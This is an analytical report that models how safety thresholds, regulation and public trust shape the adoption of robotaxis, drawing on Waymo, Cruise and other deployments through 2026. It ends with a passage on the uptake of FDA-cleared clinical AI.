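Even after a company proves its cars are safe enough, few people will start using them on the first day. Some will wait to hear how their friends get on, and others will want a safer car than the regulator requires. Both delays affect the adoption curve, and researchers usually model them separately.

### Two models of adoption

Frank Bass published the standard model of imitation in 1969:

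dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of the market that has adopted the product, and t is time in years. The constant p measures outside influence, such as news and advertising, and q measures how strongly people copy earlier adopters. Across many products, p averages about 0.03 and q about 0.38. With those values, people who haven't yet adopted do so at a rate of 3% a year at first and 22% a year after about six and a half years, when half the market has adopted.

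In the basic model, everyone has the same p and q. Fibich and Golan found in *Diffusion of new products with heterogeneous consumers* that if people differ in only one of the two and anyone can influence anyone else, adoption is always slower than in a uniform population. Forecasts that ignore such differences may therefore overestimate the speed of adoption.

In a threshold model, each person adopts as soon as the product passes their own bar. If the bar is safety, the share of people willing to use a car with a safety multiple of M is the share whose threshold is M or lower. The lines that Liu and colleagues fitted to their survey answers provide such a distribution. For deaths in South Korea, combining the line with the actual death rate on the roads gives

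willing share = 0.148 + 0.096 × ln M

Each doubling of safety therefore wins over about 7% of the population.

| Times as safe as current traffic | Willing, South Korea | Willing, China |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 8% |
| 2 | 21% | 13% |
| 5 | 30% | 19% |
| 10 | 37% | 24% |
| 20 | 44% | 29% |
| 100 | 59% | 41% |

These shares are only a rough guide to demand, because respondents said which death rates they would accept from self-driving cars, not whether they would ride in one. But the shares are close to the one comparable American figure. Shariff and colleagues found 11% of American respondents willing to ride in a car 10% safer than the average driver. At that level of safety, the fitted lines give 16% for South Korea and 9% for China.

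Americans' safety thresholds may cluster more at higher levels. Bonnefon reports in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that 93% of respondents thought they were at least 10% safer than the average driver, and that those who rated themselves 70% to 95% safer wanted cars that eliminated around 90% of accidents. If many people have thresholds near a tenfold reduction in accidents, adoption could stay low for years and then climb quickly as the cars approach that level.

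### A worked example

Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Time and Space*, combined the two models by multiplying them. In their version, people buy a product once social influence has persuaded them to want it and the price has fallen to a level they can afford. With safety in place of price, this becomes

share using the cars = share persuaded × share whose threshold the cars meet

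Suppose driverless cars start as safe as human drivers and their rate of harm halves every two years. Suppose also that people know how safe the cars are, their thresholds follow the South Korean line, p and q have their average values, and there are always enough cars for everyone who wants a ride.

The cars launch immediately if only personal thresholds apply, but after 4.6 years if there is a legal threshold at a multiple of 5. During the wait, news and advertising still persuade people at the rate p, but there are no riders to imitate.

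| Year | Times as safe | Willing | Using, personal thresholds only | Using, legal gate at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 21% | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 28% | 7% | 0% |
| 5 | 5.7 | 31% | 10% | 5% |
| 6 | 8 | 35% | 15% | 8% |
| 8 | 16 | 41% | 27% | 19% |
| 10 | 32 | 48% | 39% | 32% |
| 12 | 64 | 55% | 50% | 45% |

The gate delays the start but makes the initial rise much steeper. By the time it opens, publicity has persuaded 13% of people, and the cars meet the safety thresholds of 30% of people. About 4% of the population therefore starts using them at once, and 7% are using them a year later. Without a gate, only 0.6% are using them a year after launch. After the initial rise, the gated curve is about as steep as the ungated one. It runs about a year and a half behind at first and about a year behind by year 12, although the launch was 4.6 years later.

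This catch-up depends on publicity during the wait. If nobody made up their mind until the cars were on the road, only 18% would be using them in year 10, instead of 32%. Slower learning would reduce adoption even more. If harm halved only every four years because companies couldn't gain experience with passengers, the cars would take 9.3 years to meet the safety threshold, and about 10% would be using them in year 10.

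The safety threshold directly stops only the 30% of people who would accept a multiple of 5 or less. The other 70% would have stayed away anyway, though they may adopt later because they have fewer riders to copy.

Official approval might also reassure people. If passing the legal test doubled how safe they thought the cars were, the willing share would rise by 7 percentage points, and the gated market would catch up with the ungated one by year 12. None of the survey data show that approval has this effect, but it is plausible for people who can't judge a crash record themselves.

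### Why adoption can stop early

Personal thresholds also limit how many people ever use the cars. If safety stopped improving at a multiple of 10, adoption in the example could not exceed 37%, however much people imitated each other. Kandler and Steele show the same effect with a price that never falls. If half the population can't afford a product, the adoption curve looks like an ordinary S but levels off at half the population.

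A legal safety threshold of 5 would not change the ceiling on adoption, because the cars pass it before they stop improving. A threshold of 20 would bar them permanently.

Some people may refuse self-driving cars at any level of safety. The smallest risk in the survey was one death a year for every 10 million people, about 850 times lower than the actual risk in South Korea. Even at that risk, acceptance on the fitted line is only 80%. The remaining 20% might want still more safety, or they might object to something else, such as giving up control of the car.

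Adoption can also stall because people are waiting for each other. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2016) analyzes models in which each person adopts once a certain share of the population has done so. If 10% of people adopt regardless of what others do, but everyone else waits until at least 15% are using the product, adoption stops at 10%. A safer car wouldn't help unless it persuaded more people to adopt without waiting for others.

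### How the gate slows supply

Companies rarely build a large fleet before they have permission to use it, because the cars would sit idle while their sensors and computers became outdated, and the regulator might still refuse. They delay building depots, charging equipment and factory capacity for similar reasons.

In the example, 4% of people want rides as soon as the gate opens. In a city of 5 million adults, that is almost 200,000 customers. If one car can serve 50 regular customers, the company needs about 3,900 cars on the first day, about as many as Waymo's entire driverless fleet had in September 2026. If the company starts with 500 cars and doubles its fleet every eight months, roughly Waymo's pace since early 2025, it would take around three and a half years to catch up, because demand would keep growing in the meantime.

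If there were too few cars, riders would face long waits or high fares, and adoption would grow with the fleet instead of jumping suddenly. Anyone looking only at ride numbers might conclude that the public was slow to trust the cars, even though the shortage was the cause.

A regulator can shorten this second delay without lowering the threshold by announcing the required multiple and the test date in advance. A company that expects to pass can then order cars and lease depots early. A company already operating in other cities can also move cars from them, so a local threshold may slow supply less than a national one.

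People who want to own a self-driving car face a longer wait. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (Litman, 2026), new vehicle technologies normally take three to five decades to reach 90% of the cars on the road, because people keep their cars for so long. A new technology's share of travel grows faster than its share of the fleet, since new cars cover more miles. Cars over ten years old make up about half the fleet but only 20% of mileage.

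### When an accident raises perceived risk

People compare their thresholds with how safe they think the cars are. An accident can therefore reduce adoption even if the true crash rate hasn't changed.

Suppose a widely reported crash in year 6 leads everyone to double their estimate of the danger. The cars are eight times as safe as human drivers, but now seem only four times as safe. With personal thresholds only, the share of people using them falls from 15% to 12%, so about a fifth of riders leave. With a legal gate, the regulator closes the service and use falls from 8% to zero. If harm keeps halving every two years and nobody revises their fears, the cars will again seem five times as safe as human drivers after about eight months.

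The reaction to real accidents may have been larger than this. If Americans respond to risk as the South Korean respondents did, the 10-point rise in fear of self-driving cars around the fatal crashes of early 2018 corresponds to perceived risk nearly tripling. This estimate is crude because it compares answers to different questions in different countries, and the accidents may not have caused all of the rise in fear.

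In *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2017) listed overreaction to accidents among the main obstacles to adoption. In a later paper, they warn that launching too early could create reluctance that is hard to overcome. This risk is the best argument for a gate on adoption grounds. In the example, cars launched at human parity crash five times as often per mile as cars launched at the gate, and these crashes happen while most people are still forming an opinion. If one of them caused a lasting loss of trust, launching earlier could lead to fewer users in the end.

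The Bass model can't reproduce a loss of users, because it counts only first-time adoption. A negative q can represent bad publicity, with each user discouraging others from adopting. With p at 0.03 and q at −0.06, adoption stalls at half the market, but nobody who has adopted quits. Young also assumes that adopters never quit. That assumption suits a car someone has already bought better than a taxi service that riders can quickly abandon.

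### Models that include trust and uncertainty

Young's model of social learning comes closer to how people might judge safety. Each person starts with a belief about how good the innovation is and updates it after hearing about other users' experiences. They adopt once they expect the benefit to exceed their cost. The number of reports they need is about

n = τ × (c − μ₀) ÷ (μ − c)

Here μ₀ is the benefit they expect at first, μ is the true benefit and c is their cost. The constant τ measures, in number of reports, how firmly they hold their initial belief. If someone has a τ of 20 and their initial estimate is twice as far below the cost as the true benefit is above it, they would need to hear reports of 40 rides. People who know few riders will take longer to reach that number.

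In this model, adoption depends on the total experience of all users to date, so a company that waits to meet a safety threshold also delays the evidence that would win over skeptics. Growth always slows at first, because the people who need no evidence adopt immediately and everyone else has little to go on. A pause after a promising launch could therefore be an ordinary stage of learning rather than a sign that the public has rejected the cars.

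Dawid, Kohlweyer and colleagues (2024) simulated competing carmakers whose customers are unsure about the performance and safety of self-driving cars. Customers can buy a self-driving car, buy a conventional one, or wait. Carmakers either announce the date of their next model or commit to a minimum quality. In the simulation, those that committed to quality had a competitive advantage. This suggests that a company may gain by setting its own safety threshold, even where the law doesn't require one. The simulation covers car sales, so the advantage may be smaller for robotaxis, which customers can try for the price of one ride.

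Other models of self-driving cars focus on transport and cost. *Diffusion of connected and autonomous vehicles concerning mode choice, policy interventions* covers the UK from 2020 to 2070 and combines a Bass model with a model of how people choose between private cars, shared cars and buses. Changes in traffic feed back into adoption. *Towards a quantitative method to analyze the long-term innovation diffusion* gives each level of automation its own fleet, technical maturity, price and usefulness. In a Dutch case study, cars at Levels 4 and 5 reached only 34% of the fleet by around 2100. Either model could include a safety threshold as a limit on when each kind of vehicle becomes available.

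Surveys of people who live with robotaxis can help set the values in such models. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) surveyed travelers about autonomous taxis already in full operation, and about 66% trusted the technology to be reliable and stable. It also asked whether media reports and widespread use, which correspond roughly to p and q in the Bass model, increased people's trust. Trust isn't the same as use, though. The 66% figure is also far above the share willing to accept the cars in the South Korean and Chinese surveys at any multiple reached so far, so either familiarity makes a large difference or the questions measure different things.

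### Forecasts and where things stand

Early forecasts were far too optimistic. In 2015, Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving car project, predicted that his son would never need a driver's license because the cars would be everywhere by 2019. In 2019, he expected "hundreds or maybe thousands" of them on the road within five years. That was about right, since Waymo had 700 in early 2025.

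Litman also cites several reports from 2017, including *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, to show that optimists expected most vehicles to drive themselves by 2030. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo covers less than 0.01% of that at its pace in the first half of 2026. Driverless mileage would have to double about every four months to exceed half of US driving by the end of 2030. Goldman Sachs projects a much more modest share by then, about 8% of the US rideshare market.

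Litman's forecast is among the most cautious. He considers Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere in normal conditions, and assumes they will go on sale in the late 2020s.

| Decade | Share of new cars | Share of all cars | Share of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030s | 2–5% | 1–2% | 1–4% |
| 2040s | 20–40% | 10–20% | 10–30% |
| 2050s | 40–60% | 20–40% | 30–50% |
| 2060s | 80–100% | 40–60% | 50–80% |

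Litman bases these figures on earlier car technologies. Automatic transmissions took about 50 years to spread through the market, and airbags took 25. Litman points out that many optimists had a financial interest in the industry and drew comparisons with digital cameras and smartphones, which are cheaper and shorter-lived than cars.

The comparison with transmissions also has a weakness. People had to buy or borrow a car with an automatic transmission to use one, whereas one robotaxi can serve dozens of people who keep their old cars. If Waymo's annual mileage kept doubling every nine months, as its total mileage did in early 2026, it would reach 1% of US travel around the end of 2031 and 10% around 2034, about a decade before the middle of Litman's range. Growth that fast rarely lasts through ten doublings, and Waymo's cars still can't drive everywhere. Even so, Litman's forecast may be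 a better guide to the adoption of private self-driving cars than of robotaxis.

The law eventually sped up the adoption of airbags. Early versions were expensive and sometimes killed people, but they became safer and cheaper. Some models had them as standard from 1988, and a federal mandate made them universal ten years later. Regulators who hold back driverless cars today could one day require them, at least for some uses.

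### Telling a safety-driven curve from a price-driven one

Litman's forecast is mainly about price. Its stages run from a large price premium in the 2030s to a minimal one in the 2050s. Safety thresholds could produce the same adoption curve, because a steadily rising safety multiple would bring in new groups of customers over time, as a steadily falling price does.

Kandler and Steele demonstrate the problem with black-and-white television in the United States. The price of a set started at $1,283 and fell by about 8.7% a year while incomes rose. They assumed that families would spend up to an eleventh of their annual income on a set, and found that falling prices alone produced roughly the right adoption curve. A Bass model with no prices in it did too. They conclude that the cause of an adoption curve usually can't be inferred from its shape.

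The shape of an adoption curve can sometimes rule out a cause. Young proved that adoption driven by contact with earlier users, as in the Bass model, can't keep accelerating once half the market has adopted, however much people differ. If robotaxi use kept accelerating past that point, simple imitation alone couldn't explain it. But this test can only be applied after half the market has adopted, and it requires knowing how large the market will eventually be.

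Looking at who rides and when they change their minds helps show whether price or safety is the main barrier to adoption. If it is price, wealthier people should adopt first, and use should jump after a fare cut. If it is safety, the first riders should be people with low safety thresholds, including those who don't think much of their own driving, whatever their income. Use should also fall after a serious crash, even if fares and waiting times stay the same, and it should fall in other cities where the company runs the same software. An increase on the day a permit takes effect shows that the legal restriction was holding back demand, but not whether people who still stay away are worried about safety or money.

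Companies can make these signs harder to interpret by cutting fares after a crash to win riders back. A robotaxi company could get a clearer answer from an experiment that offers randomly chosen people a discount, an independent summary of its crash record, both or neither, and compares how many take a ride. If the discount brings in many new riders and the safety summary hardly any, making the cars safer is unlikely to speed up adoption much, unless the summary failed to change what people believed about the risk. The company should also ask participants how dangerous they think the cars are.

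## What the robotaxi rollout shows

Waymo's ridership grew very quickly for two years and then slowed. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months (Harvey, 2025, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*). In a January 2026 filing with California regulators, Waymo reported more than 450,000, a doubling time of about 11 months. By May the figure was 500,000, according to the Miami Herald, and at that rate of growth the next doubling would take more than two years. Harvey had expected a million weekly rides by early 2026 if growth continued, and Waymo was aiming to reach a million during 2026. In November, the company still put the total at more than half a million (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

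The true figure for autumn 2026 was probably somewhat higher. Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). California had accounted for about two-thirds of Waymo's rides in January and May. If that share held in September, the national total would be about 540,000 a week. If California's share of rides instead matched its share of the fleet, about 55%, the total would be closer to 650,000. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives a much higher estimate, but it assumes 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, which is about the total for the whole state.

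California requires robotaxi companies to report their trips, so its figures are more detailed. The totals below come from *Visualizing Waymo's Rise In Ridership* for 2023, the data site Platform Aeronaut for 2024 and 2025, and Hubbard for 2026.

| September | Rides in California | Compared with a year earlier | Rides added | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38,473 | | | |
| 2024 | 354,124 | 9.2 times | 315,651 | 3.7 months |
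| 2025 | 1,016,546 | 2.9 times | 662,422 | 7.9 months |
| 2026 | 1,528,823 | 1.5 times | 512,277 | 20 months |

Waymo added fewer rides in the third year than in the second. This is more surprising than a drop in percentage growth, which nearly always happens as a service gets bigger. On an S-shaped adoption curve, the yearly gain should keep rising until around half the market has adopted. Robotaxis had less than 1% of the US rideshare market in 2025, so saturation is an unlikely explanation, although San Francisco may be closer to saturation than the country as a whole.

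Miles driven overstate how fast robotaxi adoption is growing. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove nearly twice as many miles in California as a year earlier but provided only 53% more rides. Projections based on its mileage are therefore likely to be too optimistic, including the earlier projection that robotaxis would reach 10% of US travel around 2034.

Waymo's fleet and the number of cities it serves have grown faster than its ridership. It served five cities in late 2025, according to CBS News, and 15 metropolitan areas by October 2026, according to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. (Other counts from that autumn range from 13 to 15, partly because some treat San José as a separate city.) Herger puts the October fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles, about six times the 700 it had in early 2025, while weekly rides had grown to between 2.2 and 2.6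 times their April 2025 level.

### Why Waymo left the freeways twice

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025 and stopped them six months later. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains why. Six times in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or put more weight on avoiding other hazards.

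Waymo's own safety committee halted freeway driving after the May incidents, and the company recalled 3,871 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them, so it could update the software itself, and it finished by June 29. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that the recall was the fleet's sixth and that federal investigations into the driving software were continuing. The week of the freeway halt, Waymo also paused all service in Atlanta to work on detecting flooded roads, and stopped in Dallas and Houston ahead of severe weather (Quartz, 2026). Public freeway rides resumed on July 29, first in Phoenix (Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026)).

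California's trip data allow a rough estimate of how many rides Waymo lost to the pause. Waymo provided about 330,000 rides a week in the state in April, 315,000 in June, and an average of 288,000 in July and August. Its total for the three summer months was about 440,000 rides, or 10%, lower than it would have been at the April level. The loss is larger if ridership would otherwise have grown.

The freeway pause may not have caused all of this loss. June was the first full month without freeways, but most of the decline came later, when nothing further had closed. Some of the decline may have been an ordinary summer lull. The average trip with a passenger barely shortened, from 3.95 miles in May to 3.89 in June, so either few riders had been using freeways or most of those who had accepted a slower route. Ridership jumped by 24% in September, but freeway access was not the only thing that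 had changed by then. Waymo had also received permission to expand.

Waymo's California rides fell by a third in June 2025, when the company suspended service during protests in which people vandalized its cars. Donnelly (2025) notes in *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California* that the drop was unrelated to how the cars drove.

The software update did not solve the construction problem. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent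 hazard to public safety". The DMV's spokesman told KQED that they had kept entering construction zones despite the earlier restrictions and fixes (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

Waymo said that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the company still stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well, where the DMV has no authority, to "evaluate our performance". Waymo had used freeways in only five of its service areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), and rides on ordinary streets continued everywhere. A week after the order, the DMV had given no date for lifting it.

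### Cars, customers and permits

Safety problems explain some of Waymo's interruptions, but growth in California had started to slow before the first freeway pause. Between October 2025 and April 2026, weekly rides there rose only 20%. A shortage of cars, weak demand or slow permits could each have caused the slowdown.

The evidence from California doesn't suggest a general shortage of cars. Waymo fulfilled 95% to 96% of ride requests in each quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, even in the last, when requests rose by 40%. This measure could miss people who saw a long wait and never requested a ride. But Hubbard reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of the cars' miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter, and that miles driven with no ride assigned rose by half.

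Some of the extra driving may have been preparation for new areas, and Hubbard suggests that cars may also have been poorly distributed while freeway access was only partly restored. The simplest explanation is that Waymo added cars faster than it gained customers. Empty miles use electricity and wear out the cars, and they also seem to add work for staff. Cars needed remote help about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, which suggests that this work grows with total mileage.

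By contrast, in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where Waymo was just starting, tens of thousands of people had signed up for access before the company began letting them in gradually in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Herger argues that Waymo needs many more vehicles for its planned expansion to another dozen US cities and 10 other countries. It is counting on a cheaper van called the Ojai, but had only about 300 in service in August (ChinaTechNews, *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities*, 2026). A shortage of cars could therefore limit how many cities Waymo enters while some of its cars in California drive around empty.

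The permit process also delayed Waymo in California. For each new area, the DMV judges whether the cars are safe on the road, and then the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates for three expansions.

| DMV approval | Waymo's filing with the CPUC | CPUC approval | Days between approvals |
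|---|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 50 |
| March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 63 |
| November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 266 |

Waymo took 68 of the last 266 days to file its request. The CPUC then spent three months on the request before asking for more information, and another three months after receiving it. It asked how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and looks after riders during events such as power cuts, which are safety questions that a lower crash rate would not have answered.

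San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its trolleys, that robotaxis would hurt the taxi trade, and that local governments should have a say. CPUC staff ruled that these objections were outside the scope of the review. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and organizations for blind people supported the expansion.

The wait cost Waymo revenue. In July, it still couldn't charge Californians for rides in its Ojai vehicles, so it gave the rides away, according to Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026). It also couldn't add paid territory in the state for 15 months, which could easily explain why ridership flattened.

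However, growth was about as slow where the CPUC had no authority. Subtracting California's rides from Waymo's national totals leaves about 151,000 rides a week elsewhere in January and 171,000 in May, a 13% increase, compared with 10% in California. This comparison is crude because the national totals are rounded, but it suggests that California's permits were not the main reason for the slowdown in early 2026.

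These causes are hard to separate completely from safety. Before opening in a city, Waymo runs closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. A company that launches slowly because it fears a serious crash will have long waiting lists and few cars in each new city, so from the outside it will look as if it has a supply problem.

### Strict and permissive places

Self-driving cars are legal in about half of the United States, according to Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026). New York and Washington, DC, still require a human operator behind the wheel, and city leaders in Boston and Seattle have proposed banning the cars. If strict rules were the main obstacle to adoption, robotaxis should be most common in the states with the loosest rules.

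Robotaxis are most common in California, which has some of the most demanding rules of any state that allows them. This ranking is based on Herger's figures for September 2026, grouped by state.

| State | Waymo vehicles | Main cities |
|---|---|---|
| California | More than 2,100 | San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| Arizona | More than 500 | Phoenix |
| Texas | More than 450 | Austin, Dallas, Houston |
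| Florida | More than 250 | Miami, Orlando |
| Georgia | More than 200 | Atlanta |
| New York | None in driverless service | |

California's experience suggests that a demanding permit process is a much smaller obstacle than a rule requiring a human in the car. California's process can be slow, but a company can get through it. Under current law, no crash record, however good, would allow a company to run a driverless service in New York. California's experience doesn't show that strict rules help, because Waymo is based there and San Francisco is dense, rich and unusually keen on new technology.

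Strict rules may have a larger effect on when a service starts. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, nearly three years before California let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. Arizona's lighter rules probably helped, but so did Phoenix's wide, dry, regular streets. San Francisco now has more than twice as many Waymo cars as Phoenix. This fits the previous section's model, in which a legal threshold delays the launch but has less effect on how many people use the service years later.

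Waymo needed approval from both California agencies to launch in San Diego, while Florida doesn't require a state permit for driverless cars in Tampa. Yet the company opened to its first public riders in both cities on September 1, 2026, and to everyone on October 14, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The permit did matter in San Diego, where Waymo launched only 18 days after the CPUC approved it. But Waymo had planned to start there in mid-2026, so the wait seems to have delayed it by a couple of months at most. Without the delay, Waymo might also have sent cars to San Diego first and reached Tampa later.

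Two weeks after that wider opening, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas, three of them in California (Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

### How other companies removed the driver

California's permit review comes closest to a formal safety test, because the DMV decides from a company's evidence and certifications whether its cars pose an unreasonable risk. A California State Assembly paper reports that three companies have received permits to deploy cars without a human driver, but only Waymo still held one. Six companies had permission to test without a driver.

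Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, when Texas required no special permit. It put an employee in the passenger seat to watch the car, and began removing these monitors from some cars in January 2026. In this report's terms, the service was supervised at first and became autonomous one car at a time. Removing the monitors gradually is a reasonable way to limit risk, but without published mileage, outsiders can't tell what crash rate Tesla considered low enough to do so.

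Amazon's Zoox opened its robotaxi service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025. Its vehicle has no steering wheel, and federal equipment standards were written for cars with controls for a driver, so Zoox needed an exemption and started by offering free rides. A company whose software drives well can therefore still have to wait because of how its vehicle is built. Zoox had also paused driverless testing that April after a crash in Las Vegas, and recalled 270 vehicles to update their software.

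In China, robotaxi companies usually get permission city by city and in stages. A safety operator sits behind the wheel at first, then moves to the passenger seat, and finally watches remotely. Baidu, the largest operator, reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, a level Waymo had reached about six months earlier. Its rivals WeRide and Pony AI were preparing to launch in Singapore with the ride-hailing company Grab, according to Harvey. The staged approach lets a city move a company back one stage without closing its service, but officials must still judge when a company is ready for the next one.

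In the spring of 2026, Tesla and Zoox were still far smaller than Waymo, according to the Miami Herald. Tesla could start in Texas with few formalities, and it should have done better there if light regulation were enough for fast growth. It was slow to remove its monitors, which suggests that its software or its own caution limited it more than regulation did.

### How Cruise lost its service

In August 2023, California regulators gave Cruise and Waymo full approval for driverless taxi services in San Francisco, but by the end of the year Cruise had stopped operating (Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*). Within days of the approval, a Cruise car had collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked the company to halve its active fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

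On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still struck her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries. The human driver fled.

A human driver might also have hit the pedestrian. Driving on with her under the car was harder to excuse, because most people who had just hit someone would not have done it. Every Cruise car had the same fault, and the company later recalled all 950 to correct it.

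Cruise representatives met DMV officials the next day and showed them video of the crash. The DMV said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that Cruise employees had tried to play the whole recording but had internet problems. It also found that those who knew about the dragging did not mention it because they hoped the video would show it.

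The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on October 24. Its reasons included the danger of the cars and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, including in cities where no regulator had told it to. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. Cruise later paid penalties to state and federal regulators and admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

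Cruise brought back some cars with human drivers in 2024, but it never restarted its driverless taxi service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. The suspension didn't legally require General Motors to give up, but it had kept Cruise from offering rides for more than a year while Waymo grew.

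The public reaction doesn't seem to have hurt Waymo much. Its California rides were flat from October to November 2023 but rose by 28% in December, and by the following March they were 48% above the October level. In San Francisco, though, Waymo still had a waiting list, so some people could have lost interest without reducing the number of rides. The crash may also have made Waymo more cautious about expanding, which these figures couldn't show.

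### How far a good average goes

Cruise's closure is weak evidence that a regulator will shut down a safe service, because Cruise's average safety record was disputed. In the early San Francisco comparison described above, its cars crashed much more often than human drivers did. The DMV had also stopped trusting what the company told it.

Waymo's freeway ban is a better test. The company's good average did not prevent the ban, which came six weeks after Waymo finished a quarter with its lowest rate of reported collisions in California for at least seven quarters. But the crash record that Waymo usually cites excludes freeways, so that record couldn't show the DMV how safely the cars drove there. Even a good freeway average might hide a dangerous weakness in construction zones, because they make up a small share of the miles. Such a weakness would endanger workers on foot, close to cars traveling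 at high speed.

The DMV also had evidence that a known fault remained after a repair. Waymo had told federal regulators in the summer that all affected cars had the new software, and three of its cars then entered the same closure on the same day. Regulators who count near misses like these as well as injuries can find a fault before anyone is hurt. But human drivers sometimes enter closed lanes too, and the DMV's case is weaker because it explained its order without comparing how often they do so.

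Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. Regulators' decisions in 2026 suggest a somewhat different demand. In August they let Waymo expand into much of California without requiring it to be a set number of times safer than human drivers, and in November they restricted it over a specific type of mistake.

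Waymo's average record may still have helped to limit the restriction. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits outright, but let Waymo continue on ordinary streets, where its evidence of safety is strongest. Waymo had also behaved differently from Cruise, halting its own freeway service in May and reporting the fault. New state rules adopted in April 2026 also strengthened the DMV's oversight and enforcement, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered.

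To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Another hundred million miles on city streets with few injuries would not meet that condition.

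## What the uptake of clinical AI shows

A robotaxi company can't run its service until a regulator lets it remove the driver, but a company that makes software for reading scans can start selling once the FDA clears the software to assist doctors. Clinical AI has therefore spread widely while few of its makers have sought permission for it to be used without a doctor.

### Authorization and use

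The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The agency authorized 335 devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and another 181 in the first half of 2026. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology. About 96% reached the market by the least demanding route, which requires showing that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

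This count is a poor measure of use because it includes products that may have hardly any customers and omits software that the FDA doesn't regulate as a medical device, such as most note-taking programs. Those programs rely on generative AI, yet Mesko reports that no device on the list does.

Few of the listed devices have much evidence of benefit. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025 and found that only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial. Researchers had evaluated just three for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

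Insurance claims give a better idea of use. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices* searched a US database of 16 billion claims from January 2015 to June 2023. Only two uses of AI had more than 10,000 claims each: assessing coronary artery disease and detecting diabetic eye disease. Billing for a service doesn't guarantee payment. AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* describes a study of Medicare claims for 23 AI services from 2018 to 2023.

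Both studies stop in 2023, so they would miss a more recent surge. They also miss programs that hospitals pay for from their own budgets, a common arrangement because so few programs have a billing code. According to Radiology Business' *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind*, radiology had one permanent code for newer AI at the end of 2025 and was about to get a second, both for heart imaging. The article attributes the shortage of codes mainly to a lack of studies showing a clear benefit to patients, which FDA clearance usually doesn't require.

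### Software that assists a doctor

US billing rules classify clinical AI as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. Assistive programs have been adopted most widely. The American Medical Association's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice* says that revised definitions will distinguish assistive from augmentative programs more clearly from January 2027.

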